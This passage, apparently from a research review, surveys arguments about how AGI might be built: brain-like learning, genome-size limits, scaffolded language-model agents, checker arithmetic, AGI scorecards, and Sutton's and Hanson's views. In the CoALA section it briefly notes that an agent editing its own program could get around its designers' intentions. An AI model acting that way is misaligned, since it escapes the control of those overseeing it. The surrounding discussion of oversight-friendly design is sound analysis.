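His reason is that a model produces each word in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and its weights don't change between passes. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, it would have to understand matrix multiplication first and then the sentence, all within one pass, and start again for the next word. Its own notes wouldn't help, since they would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week can be clear a month later.

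Critics in the same thread reply that a model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that training could reward it for doing so well. Nobody has run the experiment. One commenter also points to work by Sakana AI in which a second network instantly converts a document into changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. He adds that if ordinary code retrained a model on its own experience in a loop, the learning would come from that code and not from imitation. If so, the missing ingredient could be an addition to language models rather than a replacement for them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a gap that fits this possibility. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually, much as an artificial network does. Language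 models have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus.

Language models have since produced new results in research mathematics, but Byrnes argues that mathematicians can fit these results into concepts they already have. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started from nothing and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within days. Byrnes still believes that people can do a kind of "figuring things out" that language models never will, but he admits that it is tricky to say what future models will be unable to do as a result. This makes his view difficult to test, because he could say that each new success did not involve figuring things out.

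### What fits in a genome

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it has four possible values. The genome can therefore carry at most about 775 megabytes of design information, which has to cover the whole body, including the brain. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands et al., 2014) estimates that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of the sequence. If only that share matters, the limit falls to about 64 megabytes.

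The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of every connection's destination would fill some 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome has only about one bit for every eight of the cerebellum's 50 billion or so granule cells. The genome must therefore contain rules that generate the wiring and leave many of the details to chance and experience.

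The inherited design is therefore not vast by the standards of modern software. John Carmack, the games programmer who founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, makes the much bolder prediction that the program for AGI will be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code", which one person could conceivably write. He also thinks that fewer than six key insights are missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

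The genome doesn't support a figure that low. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines would take up only 2 megabytes, while 775 megabytes is about 19 million lines and even 64 megabytes is 1.6 million. Machine learning gives Carmack better support, because the code that trains powerful networks is already short. But its shortness is little evidence of how soon anyone will find the right code. A reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* observed that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which nonetheless took many years of research.

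The calculation also leaves out the machinery that reads the genome. A fertilised egg contains membranes, ribosomes and thousands of kinds of protein, and an embryo's development depends on physics and chemistry that the genome doesn't specify. A one-line program can draw a detailed map if the computer already has a mapping library, and a gene may be short for the same reason. A programmer might have to write code for some of what cells do automatically. Most of that machinery probably keeps cells alive and has little to do with thought, but we can't tell from the genome's size how much of it a programmer could leave out.

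### One algorithm or many

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex repeats one algorithm everywhere. If it does, there is much less to copy. Byrnes agrees with Mountcastle and argues that someone who really understood how one cortical area works would be well on the way to understanding any other. The number of cortical layers varies from three in some places to six or more in others, but the transitions are gradual. This makes sense if the areas run the same algorithm with different settings, whereas two unrelated algorithms, such as one for sorting a list and one for solving logic puzzles, have no series of useful algorithms between them.

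The best-known experiments on this question come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT, which used ferrets because their brains are very immature at birth. The researchers removed some of the normal targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the usual sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

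Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, recorded from cells in the auditory cortex of these animals. The cells had come to respond to edges at particular angles, about as selectively as cells in normal visual cortex. Cells that responded to similar angles also clustered together, as they do in visual cortex, although the overall map was less orderly.

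Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, asked what the ferrets experienced. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound, using lights that the normal side could see. When they then showed a light that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets went to the light spout. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart through this pathway, but needed coarser stripes than normal vision requires.

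These results show that cortex that normally handles hearing can learn to handle vision, and that its input largely determines which it handles. A similar change occurs in people. Cohen and colleagues (1997), in *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading in people who had been blind from an early age. But the ferret experiments compared two sensory areas that are already alike in structure, so they provide much less evidence about whether the areas involved in planning or language run the same algorithm.

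Other experiments show that the cortical areas begin to differ before any input reaches them. Miyashita-Lin and colleagues (1999) found the usual regional patterns of gene activity in mutant mice whose cortex was never reached by fibres from the thalamus (*Early Neocortical Regionalization in the Absence of Thalamic Innervation*). Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001) added a second source of a signalling protein at the back of the embryonic mouse cortex, and some mice grew a partial duplicate of the area that maps the whiskers (*Neocortex Patterning by the Secreted Signaling Molecule FGF8*). Adult areas also differ visibly, and the motor cortex, for example, has a much thinner input layer than the visual cortex.

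Byrnes can accept all this, because he allows that genes set the wiring plan and the local settings. The evidence fits a common learning procedure with inherited regional adjustments, at least in the sensory areas. It is still unclear how much those adjustments matter, which a small team would need to know. Byrnes cites a count of 180 distinguishable areas and says engineers could copy their arrangement from the neuroscience literature. He also doubts they would need to copy all of it, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job.

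### LeCun's modules and Hawkins's columns

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has proposed a design with a similar division of labour that doesn't require decoding the cortex. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes modules for perception, short-term memory, action and cost, and a world model that predicts what will happen next. Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for each task. Part of the cost module is fixed, like hunger and pain in Byrnes's account, and part learns to predict future costs.

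To plan, the system proposes a series of actions, predicts and scores their results, and adjusts the series until the predicted results score well. It then takes the first action and plans again. The world model predicts a summary of the scene and ignores unpredictable detail, so it might predict where a car will be but not how every leaf beside the road will move. People choose the modules, which learn through ordinary neural-network training. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complicated task into manageable steps, which seems to be a large part of general intelligence.

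Parts of the design work. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran et al., 2025) describes a world model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used the model to plan in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. This supports planning with a learned world model, but not the hope of learning from as little data as a brain does, since a million hours is around 900 times as long as a three-month-old has been awake.

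LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, to develop these ideas. In March 2026 it announced just over a billion dollars in funding. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it was starting with fundamental research and, unlike a typical start-up, would not release a product within months. AMI Labs has so much money that its work can't show whether a small, cheap project would be enough.

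Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, follows the cortex much more closely. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns and that each one learns complete models of objects. A column learns by recording what it senses at each location as the body moves. Someone touching a coffee cup in the dark with one finger has to feel several places to identify it. With the whole hand, one grasp may be enough, because the columns receiving input from different fingers in effect vote on what the object is.

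The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Hawkins's company Numenta and is now an independent non-profit, has implemented this theory in an open-source program called Monty. Leadholm and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It learned to recognise the objects and their orientation from relatively little experience, and it could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. This result is encouraging because Byrnes finds these abilities missing in language models. But recognising cups and tools is a long way from language, and Hawkins's claim that the same mechanism handles abstract thought is still largely untested.

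Hawkins builds in a detailed theory of what a cortical column does, while LeCun copies only the brain's broad arrangement and relies on standard training for the rest. Byrnes considers existing simulations of the cortex unimpressive toys, because a correct and complete one could do what the cortex does.

### The pace of neuroscience and the lack of a rival

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes says that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is far easier than understanding it in full. Many people think brain-like AGI must be centuries away because the brain is so complicated, but he argues that most of that complexity is the product of learning and that engineers don't need to reproduce it by hand.

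He also argues that the learning algorithm has to be simple because it has to be general. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which is very different from anything our ancestors encountered. Byrnes can imagine a learner working it out from broad regularities, such as that things are often made of other things, but not from an elaborate collection of special tricks. This is a good answer to people who think the task is hopeless, but it doesn't show how soon it could be done, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it does.

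Another objection is that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long after they become possible. He gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, and notes that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite the incentives of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. An idea that is simple in hindsight can still take decades to find. This explains how the algorithm could remain undiscovered, but it also weakens the case for expecting a small team to find it soon.

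No system built this way yet competes with language models. Byrnes says he would expect this, because language models get human knowledge almost directly from text, while a brain-like learner would have to start from nothing. Such a learner would attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models can't. His explanation is reasonable, but it means that the lack of results so far is very weak evidence about whether he is right. We might still expect earlier signs of success, because the brain evolved in steps that each had to be useful to an animal, so an incomplete copy of its algorithm might do something useful too.

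Some researchers doubt that the algorithm is missing. Beren Millidge, quoted by a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, says that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". But artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through many layers, and neuroscientists widely agree that real neurons can't do this in its standard form. They have proposed many substitutes that might achieve much the same result. If the brain uses one of these, engineers may already be using something close to its learning algorithm, and the remaining differences may lie in the data they give it, how they reward it and whether it keeps learning after training ends.

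## The case for adding human-like faculties to language models in code

If engineers already have something close to the brain's learning algorithm, today's systems may lack the faculties that surround it. Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who had worked for about twenty years on how the brain directs its own thinking, made this argument in 2023, soon after hobbyists began wrapping language models in scripts that let them pursue goals. He compared a bare language model to a person with a superb automatic command of language but no goals, no control over attention and no memory of past events. He thought ordinary code could supply these faculties, and that the result might well become dangerously capable before any other kind of AGI did.

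### Herd's two missing faculties

Psychologists use the term "executive function" for the ways a mind manages itself, such as choosing a goal, keeping to it, noticing a failure and trying something else. Herd points out that with a plain chatbot, the user does all this. The user has a goal, writes a prompt, judges the answer, and either follows up or tries different wording.

A script can take over much of that work. AutoGPT, an open-source program from early 2023, took a user's goal and prompted a language model to break it into subgoals. It used the model to carry out an action for each subgoal, such as a web search, and then called the same model again, changing only the prompt, to judge whether the subgoal was complete.

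Episodic memory is memory for particular events. When a person meets part of an old situation again, the hippocampus fills in the rest. In the coded version, the script saves a text record of each step and converts each record into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. To recall something, the script finds the records whose numbers are closest to the present situation's and pastes those records into the model's input. Herd thought this would also keep the model focused on relevant material, because models seemed to make better use of a short, relevant input than a very long one.

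He expected the two faculties to strengthen each other. In his example, an agent tries and fails to order a hairbrush online. If it searches its memory using the whole episode as the query, it may retrieve anything that mentions hairbrushes. But if the script first has the model identify which part of the task is causing trouble, in this case the order form, the agent can search for earlier orders on similar websites. Memory also helps with planning, since an agent can plan in outline, store the details of each part, and retrieve them when it reaches that part.

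The mechanism is plausible, but Herd had no measurements of it. The same connection can also spread mistakes, since an agent that misdiagnoses its problem will retrieve the wrong memories and then plan from them. Herd acknowledged that AutoGPT had done little that was useful, often got stuck in loops, and wandered off its task much as people with damage to the prefrontal cortex do. He expected fixes to come quickly but declined to give dates, and he doubted that these additions alone would turn the models of 2023 into dangerous AI.

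Herd argues that progress could be fast because individuals and small firms can contribute, since trying out a new script is cheap compared with training a model. Scripts are indeed cheaper to try, but a small firm still has to rent the model, the most expensive part of its system, from a company that spent heavily to train it. Herd's argument therefore supports quick progress by small teams only if somebody else keeps paying for large-scale training.

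Herd was right that wrapped models would become the normal product, but less accurate about what only a wrapper could do. He wrote that a language model gets a single pass to make a decision and cannot stop to consider it from several angles. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the models often detect a mistake and switch approach along the way. Training has therefore produced some of the executive function that Herd wanted to write in code.

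### One pass through an agent

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents a general plan for such systems, called CoALA. It compares language models to the rules in Soar. A Soar rule changes working memory and a language model extends a text, so one can think of the model as a huge set of rules that nobody had to write. According to the paper, the older architectures lost popularity partly because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. A language model eases both problems, and CoALA keeps the memories and the decision loop that architectures like Soar built around their rules.

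One of their examples is an assistant for an online shop. Suppose a customer tells it she wants boots like her last pair, but warmer, and needs them by Friday.

The agent's code first places the customer's message in working memory, which here is a set of variables that persists from one call of the model to the next. It then retrieves information by searching the record of her past purchases, which is the agent's episodic memory, and the list of goods for sale, which is its semantic memory, or memory for facts. Both terms come from psychology, but the agent's memories only loosely resemble human ones. A human shop assistant might suddenly remember, without searching, that this customer had complained about laces, whereas the agent finds only what its search was set up to find. Sumers and colleagues say that recall adapted to the situation remains understudied in language agents.

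Next it plans. The model proposes several actions, perhaps showing her one of two pairs of boots or asking about her budget. The model or a coded rule then scores each action, and the code selects the best. This imitates how people deliberate, but a programmer usually sets the amount of deliberation in advance, while people think longer about more important decisions. Herd suggested copying that too, with a formula that adds up expected reward, risk and time pressure. The agent would keep thinking until the total passed a threshold. He admitted that the numbers would be arbitrary, but thought human decisions were probably no less so.

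When the agent acts, code converts the chosen option into a catalogue search or a message to the customer. This step occupies the same place in the sequence as bodily movement does in humans, but otherwise the two have little in common. An agent on the internet can open thousands of pages at once or start again after a failure, so its best way of making decisions may differ from a human's.

The agent then checks the result of its action. CoALA has no separate stage for this, so the result enters working memory and the next cycle evaluates it. In Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, the model writes a short program for a task, the game runs it, and a further call to the model judges from the feedback whether the task is complete. In the shop, ordinary code can confirm that the boots are in stock in her size and will arrive by Friday, but only the model can judge whether they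 are warmer. People also monitor their own work, but unlike the agent, they can try the boots on.

Finally, the agent stores what happened. After the conversation, the model writes a summary, and the code adds it to the customer's record. The agent may write to that record but can only read the stock list and its own program, because an agent that edits its own program can introduce bugs or get around its designers' intentions. Of the five faculties, this one least resembles its human counterpart. Serving a thousand customers makes a person better at the job, but it only gives this agent a thousand notes and leaves its model unchanged. CoALA does allow an agent to retrain its model on experience, though this takes much more computation than saving text.

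The notes also don't fade as memories do. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that CoALA separates facts from experiences in name without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it turns into a lasting habit. The agent should remember the price of the boots until the shop changes it, but it has no reason to remember next winter that the customer was once in a hurry. ACT-R, despite its limits, does have an equation for how memories fade.

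The design keeps little of the psychology, though a crude copy may still work. CoALA gives engineers a good checklist of functions, but they still have to invent a way to implement each one.

Sumers and colleagues themselves recommend using hand-written code sparingly, to implement general algorithms that make up for a known weakness of the model. For example, a model that produces its answer a word at a time may commit too early to a bad line of thought, and code for tree search can make it explore several. They also say that an elaborate decision procedure can fit one problem very well, as Voyager's fits Minecraft, while a simple one carries over more easily to new problems. This trade-off is a difficulty for anyone hoping to reach AGI by adding procedures, because AGI requires breadth.

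They also ask whether stronger models will make the code unnecessary. A future model might keep its whole history in a very long input and list and weigh its options there, or do all of this internally with no visible reasoning. They think these extremes are unlikely in the near term, but they expect longer inputs to make coded memory less important. If they are right, the next model may make a small firm's clever memory system unnecessary.

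### Why checking matters so much

Small error rates compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a checker catches and fixes four out of five errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The agent then completes more than twice as many tasks with the same model.

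This is probably the best argument for coded parts, because the checker needn't be especially good. But the benefit is limited. With the same checker, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Cutting errors to a fifth only lets the agent handle tasks about five times as long at the same success rate.

The calculation treats errors at different steps as independent, but real errors cluster because a model understands some tasks much better than others. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right on half of all tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but without a checker the agent now completes 48% of tasks instead of 36%. The checker raises that to 83%, a smaller gain than the simple calculation gives. This assumes that the checker works equally well on both kinds of task, but it will probably do worst on the tasks that the model understands badly.

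The problem is more serious if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model, which is likely when it is the same model with a different prompt. If the model wrongly classes a lining as warm, it will choose the wrong boots and then approve the choice. Suppose half of the model's errors come from such misunderstandings, and the checker catches none of these but four in five of the rest. It then repairs only 40% of errors, and the chance of completing 20 steps is 54%. Sumers and colleagues list overconfidence and hallucinated self-evaluation among the problems that hold back more complex decision-making in agents.

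Checkers can also introduce errors. If a checker repairs four errors in five but replaces one correct step in a hundred with a wrong one, the success rate falls from 82% to 67%. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be repaired.

The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where something other than the model can check the answer. Tests show whether a program does what they require, and a calendar shows whether two appointments overlap. Much human work, such as advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit, has no such check, and a second opinion from the same model helps much less than the arithmetic suggests.

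### Scoring models on human faculties

Herd gave an expert's impression of what models lack. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure it in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and take their list of faculties from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different mental tests and using statistics to find which abilities tend to vary together. Most of the main intelligence tests given to individuals now draw on it.

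The scheme divides ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, into narrower ones with sample tasks. A system that scores 100% is an AGI by this definition.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
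| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The sample tasks are ordinary, such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft from yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compare it to amnesia.

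The result supports Herd on memory, but the test barely measures executive function, the other faculty he says is missing. Planning counts for 1% of the total, and GPT-5 got full marks for it. Another 1% is for "adaptation", which the testers assess with a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning and the player must work out the new one from being told "right" or "wrong". Psychologists have long used that task to test executive function, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. That question is crucial for Herd, because a system that needs a person to prompt it at every turn is relying on that person's executive function.

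Although the scores support his diagnosis, Hendrycks and colleagues reject the usual coded remedies. They describe very long inputs and document search as "capability contortions", in which a system's strength in one area masks its weakness in another. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. They don't accept document search, which fetches facts from a database, as a substitute for memory that grows with experience. They instead suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, which is closer to Byrnes's view that real learning has to change the learner.

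Herd could fairly reply that a performance test should measure only whether the system answers correctly. An agent that saves notes could surely recall an address from this morning. It would have more trouble applying a user's corrections consistently over a long time without a reminder, because it would have to recognise each time that an old note was relevant. So it looks as if simple code could supply only some of the missing 10%.

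The totals also need care because the weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, and people grade the answers by hand. A plain sum can hide gaps behind strengths, so a system could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same results with averages that are more sensitive to low scores. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 for fluency and zero for avoiding hallucinations. The ordinary average is 33.5, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is close to zero. GPT-5 scored zero on every part of memory storage, so the choice of average makes no difference there.

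No official score for a model later than GPT-5 seems to have appeared. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still cited GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so its 2025 score of 57% is a poor guide to current models.

### Cognitive emulation

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture co-wrote that definition with many others. Herd uses code to add faculties so that a model can do more. Conjecture's own proposal, cognitive emulation, would instead use code to break a task into small steps, each of the kind a person would take, so that people can follow and limit what the whole system does.

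For example, a shop might handle a refund request in separate steps. Code looks up the order. The model reads the customer's letter and determines only whether she says the goods arrived damaged or that she changed her mind. Code then applies the shop's thirty-day rule, the model drafts a reply, and a final step checks the record and pauses for human review if anything looks odd. A manager could read through the steps and find the one that went wrong. If the shop instead gave the letter to a powerful model and told it to handle the request, the manager would see only the outcome.

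Conjecture calls any computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and wants to use as little of it as possible and record where each piece is. The resulting system should have roughly human abilities and fail in roughly human ways. As a test, a company should be able to replace the people in any scheme with these systems without changing the scheme's behavior much. Existing laws and institutions might then be able to handle these systems, since they already handle humans.

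None of this supports the claim that general intelligence could arrive quickly, since Conjecture chose the slower path for safety. A footnote in its proposal compares its systems to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue needed a great deal of bespoke human work, while AlphaZero, which taught itself, is both stronger and in some sense simpler. Conjecture accepts that its own systems have the same disadvantage as Deep Blue. Cognitive emulation would therefore need either a coordinated slowdown or very patient customers to avoid being overtaken.

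By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour had made cognitive emulation the last of five phases in Conjecture's plans. The first was Tactics, a platform that manages the databases, logins and servers behind small AI programs. They had found that poor infrastructure slowed their researchers down more than any shortage of ideas. The second was CTAC, a programming language with built-in calls to a language model, which they described as an early proof of concept. Next came methods for combining many small programs and for teaching a model selected facts while monitoring what else it learned. They said they had already done a fair amount of work on cognitive emulation, but they put off explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it.

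In the roadmap, Leahy and Alfour also warn about agents that write their own parts. They admire Voyager, which saves each successful Minecraft program as a skill that later programs can reuse, and which explores more of the game with this library than without it. When they looked through the skills from one run, they found sensible ones for crafting a chest or mining coal, but also one for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. A good programmer would have written a general skill and passed it the number. If nobody tidies such a library, it fills with near-duplicates, which don't give the agent general ability.

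### Marcus and Chollet on joining networks to programs

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and another co-author of the definition, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need symbolic machinery beside them, because networks generalise by similarity to their training examples, while a symbolic rule applies to anything that fits its variables. In one of his old examples, a simple network learns to repeat numbers by training only on even numbers in binary, which all end in 0. When it then receives an odd number, it tends to end its answer in 0 as well. A one-line program that returns its input repeats any number correctly.

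In 2025 Marcus claimed that the industry had quietly adopted his view. The leading models had begun to write and run short programs while answering questions, and he counted the software that runs these programs as the symbolic half of a hybrid. He has a point, since a model that calls a calculator no longer has to approximate multiplication. But such software contains no theory of the mind. People wrote a general tool, and a trained network controls when to use it and writes the programs it runs, so this success is better evidence for combining networks with programs than for hand-coding human faculties.

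Marcus's most prominent statement of 2026 was a reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived, meaning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts Marcus's answer that Huang had provided neither evidence nor definitions. Forrester also criticises Marcus for turning from a definition he had helped to write to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence. The criticism matters here because if the standard for AGI keeps rising, it will always be possible to argue that AI lacks some ingredient, symbolic or otherwise.

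François Chollet has a more specific design in mind. In 2019, while an engineer at Google, he published a paper that proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The paper also introduced a puzzle test called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes ARC in 2025 as a prominent challenge for most new frontier models. By then Chollet had left Google and co-founded Ndea to pursue his idea.

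He distinguishes two kinds of thinking. The first is quick judgement about what resembles what, which networks are good at. The second is exact, step-by-step reasoning, which he thinks short programs capture best. A program can be inferred from two or three examples, where a network might need thousands, but the search for it is hopeless without guidance. With 50 possible operations, there are about 98 million billion ten-step programs. If a network can narrow each step to five plausible operations, fewer than ten million remain, and a computer can try them all.

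This is Newell and Simon's heuristic search with a trained network choosing what to try next. It also has an independent checker, which the reliability argument depends on. The computer runs each candidate program on the example grids and rejects any that gives a wrong answer, even if the network rated it highly. People write the search procedure and the first set of operations, while the system finds the programs and adds useful pieces of them to its library for later tasks. The hand-written code could be short, which suits a small team.

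Exact checking is hard to extend from grid puzzles to everyday tasks because it requires examples with known right answers. Every ARC puzzle includes such examples, but a manager who asks for a less risky version of a contract has none. A program that passed every test she could write down might still produce a contract she wouldn't accept.

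## The case for large-scale learning and many accumulated parts

Chollet, Herd and the builders of Soar all expect people to supply a good part of the design. Their opponents make two different arguments, which often appear together. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, bases his argument on the growth of computing power. He would accept a short list of ideas if it contained only methods of learning and search. Robin Hanson argues from the large number of tools and facts that intelligence seems to need, so he could accept hand-written parts if there were enough of them.

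### Sutton's four cases

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. Suppose a team writes expert rules that make its program as good as one that lacks the rules but uses ten times the computing power. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a rival with the same budget can afford that much computing power in less than seven years, and the rules no longer give the team an advantage.

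The team could run its rules on the new hardware too, so Sutton also argues, from historical evidence, that human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using extra computation. He concedes that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but says they do in practice, partly because time spent on one leaves less for the other.

Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played. But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge that its builders had added by hand, so it supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests.

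Go took another twenty years. Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton says all that effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. The successful programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win.

In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used what people knew about words, units of sound and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won and gradually took over the rest of language processing. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and much more data.

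Early vision programs looked for edges, for simple solid shapes, or for distinctive points that engineers had defined by hand. Sutton says modern networks use none of these and keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means applying the same small detector at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise a cat's ear in one corner can recognise it in another. Even in Sutton's example, then, designers used what they knew about images to build in a useful assumption, though a very general one.

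Sutton chose these cases after the winners were known, so they can't show how often the pattern fails. He also grants that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a small team could still reach AGI first this way if one short-term gain were enough. Sutton would answer that it isn't, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He thinks researchers should stop hand-coding simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover how to think about them.

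Sutton's argument counts against a Soar robot's rules about doorways and Conjecture's plan to write down the steps of human reasoning. It barely applies to Byrnes's proposal, because a learning algorithm copied from the cortex would be a meta-method, which Sutton could not object to in principle.

### Why Sutton doubts language models

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build ever larger language models. Sutton, who wrote it, thinks such models are the wrong starting point and explained why in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*.

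A language model learns from examples of what people said in various situations. Sutton says it therefore mimics beings who understand the world without having that understanding, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also says it has no goal. He does not count predicting the next word as one, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, nothing makes one answer better than another, so the model gets no feedback from ordinary use. Even a completely unexpected reply from a user does not change the model.

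Sutton's other reason is that the world is too big to teach in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients like and how the company works. No training set could include all of that, so he thinks a system has to learn it on the job, by changing its own weights.

Patel objected that a model trained to solve olympiad mathematics does have a goal. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, which he compared to planning, but said that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. Patel then asked why engineers couldn't start with a language model and add that kind of learning. Sutton replied that people can always start with human knowledge, but that doing so has always turned out badly because they get locked into it, though he admitted that this psychological explanation was speculative.

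Sutton's complaint about goals applies best to a model that has learned only from text. Later training that rewards correct answers gives a model something much closer to a goal in his sense. His complaint that models don't learn on the job is harder to answer. It agrees with Byrnes's view of language models and with GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

Sutton is undecided about whether language models are an example of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make them another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. He also told Patel that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

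### A few ideas or thousands

Hanson's argument does not depend on the price of computation. He developed it in 2008 in a long dispute with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They mainly argued about how suddenly AI might advance, but much of their disagreement stemmed from different views of what intelligence is made of.

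Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, his team should have become extraordinarily productive, at least at improving its own tools. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that the team would have done much better even if it could have seen modern software. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

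Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the people making them. He preferred the example of the human brain, which seemed to have an architectural improvement over the chimpanzee brain that mattered a lot. Yudkowsky later recalled Hanson replying that this was a one-time gain from letting culture accumulate knowledge.

Both explanations have some support. A person who grew up with no culture would invent very little, which supports Hanson's explanation. But a chimpanzee that grows up among people doesn't learn to read or do algebra, so some difference in the brain must come first. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest brain improvements, and says that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and primate brains would influence him. Byrnes relies on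 the genome's small size, but this doesn't settle the question, because it limits how many tools a brain can inherit, not how many it can learn.

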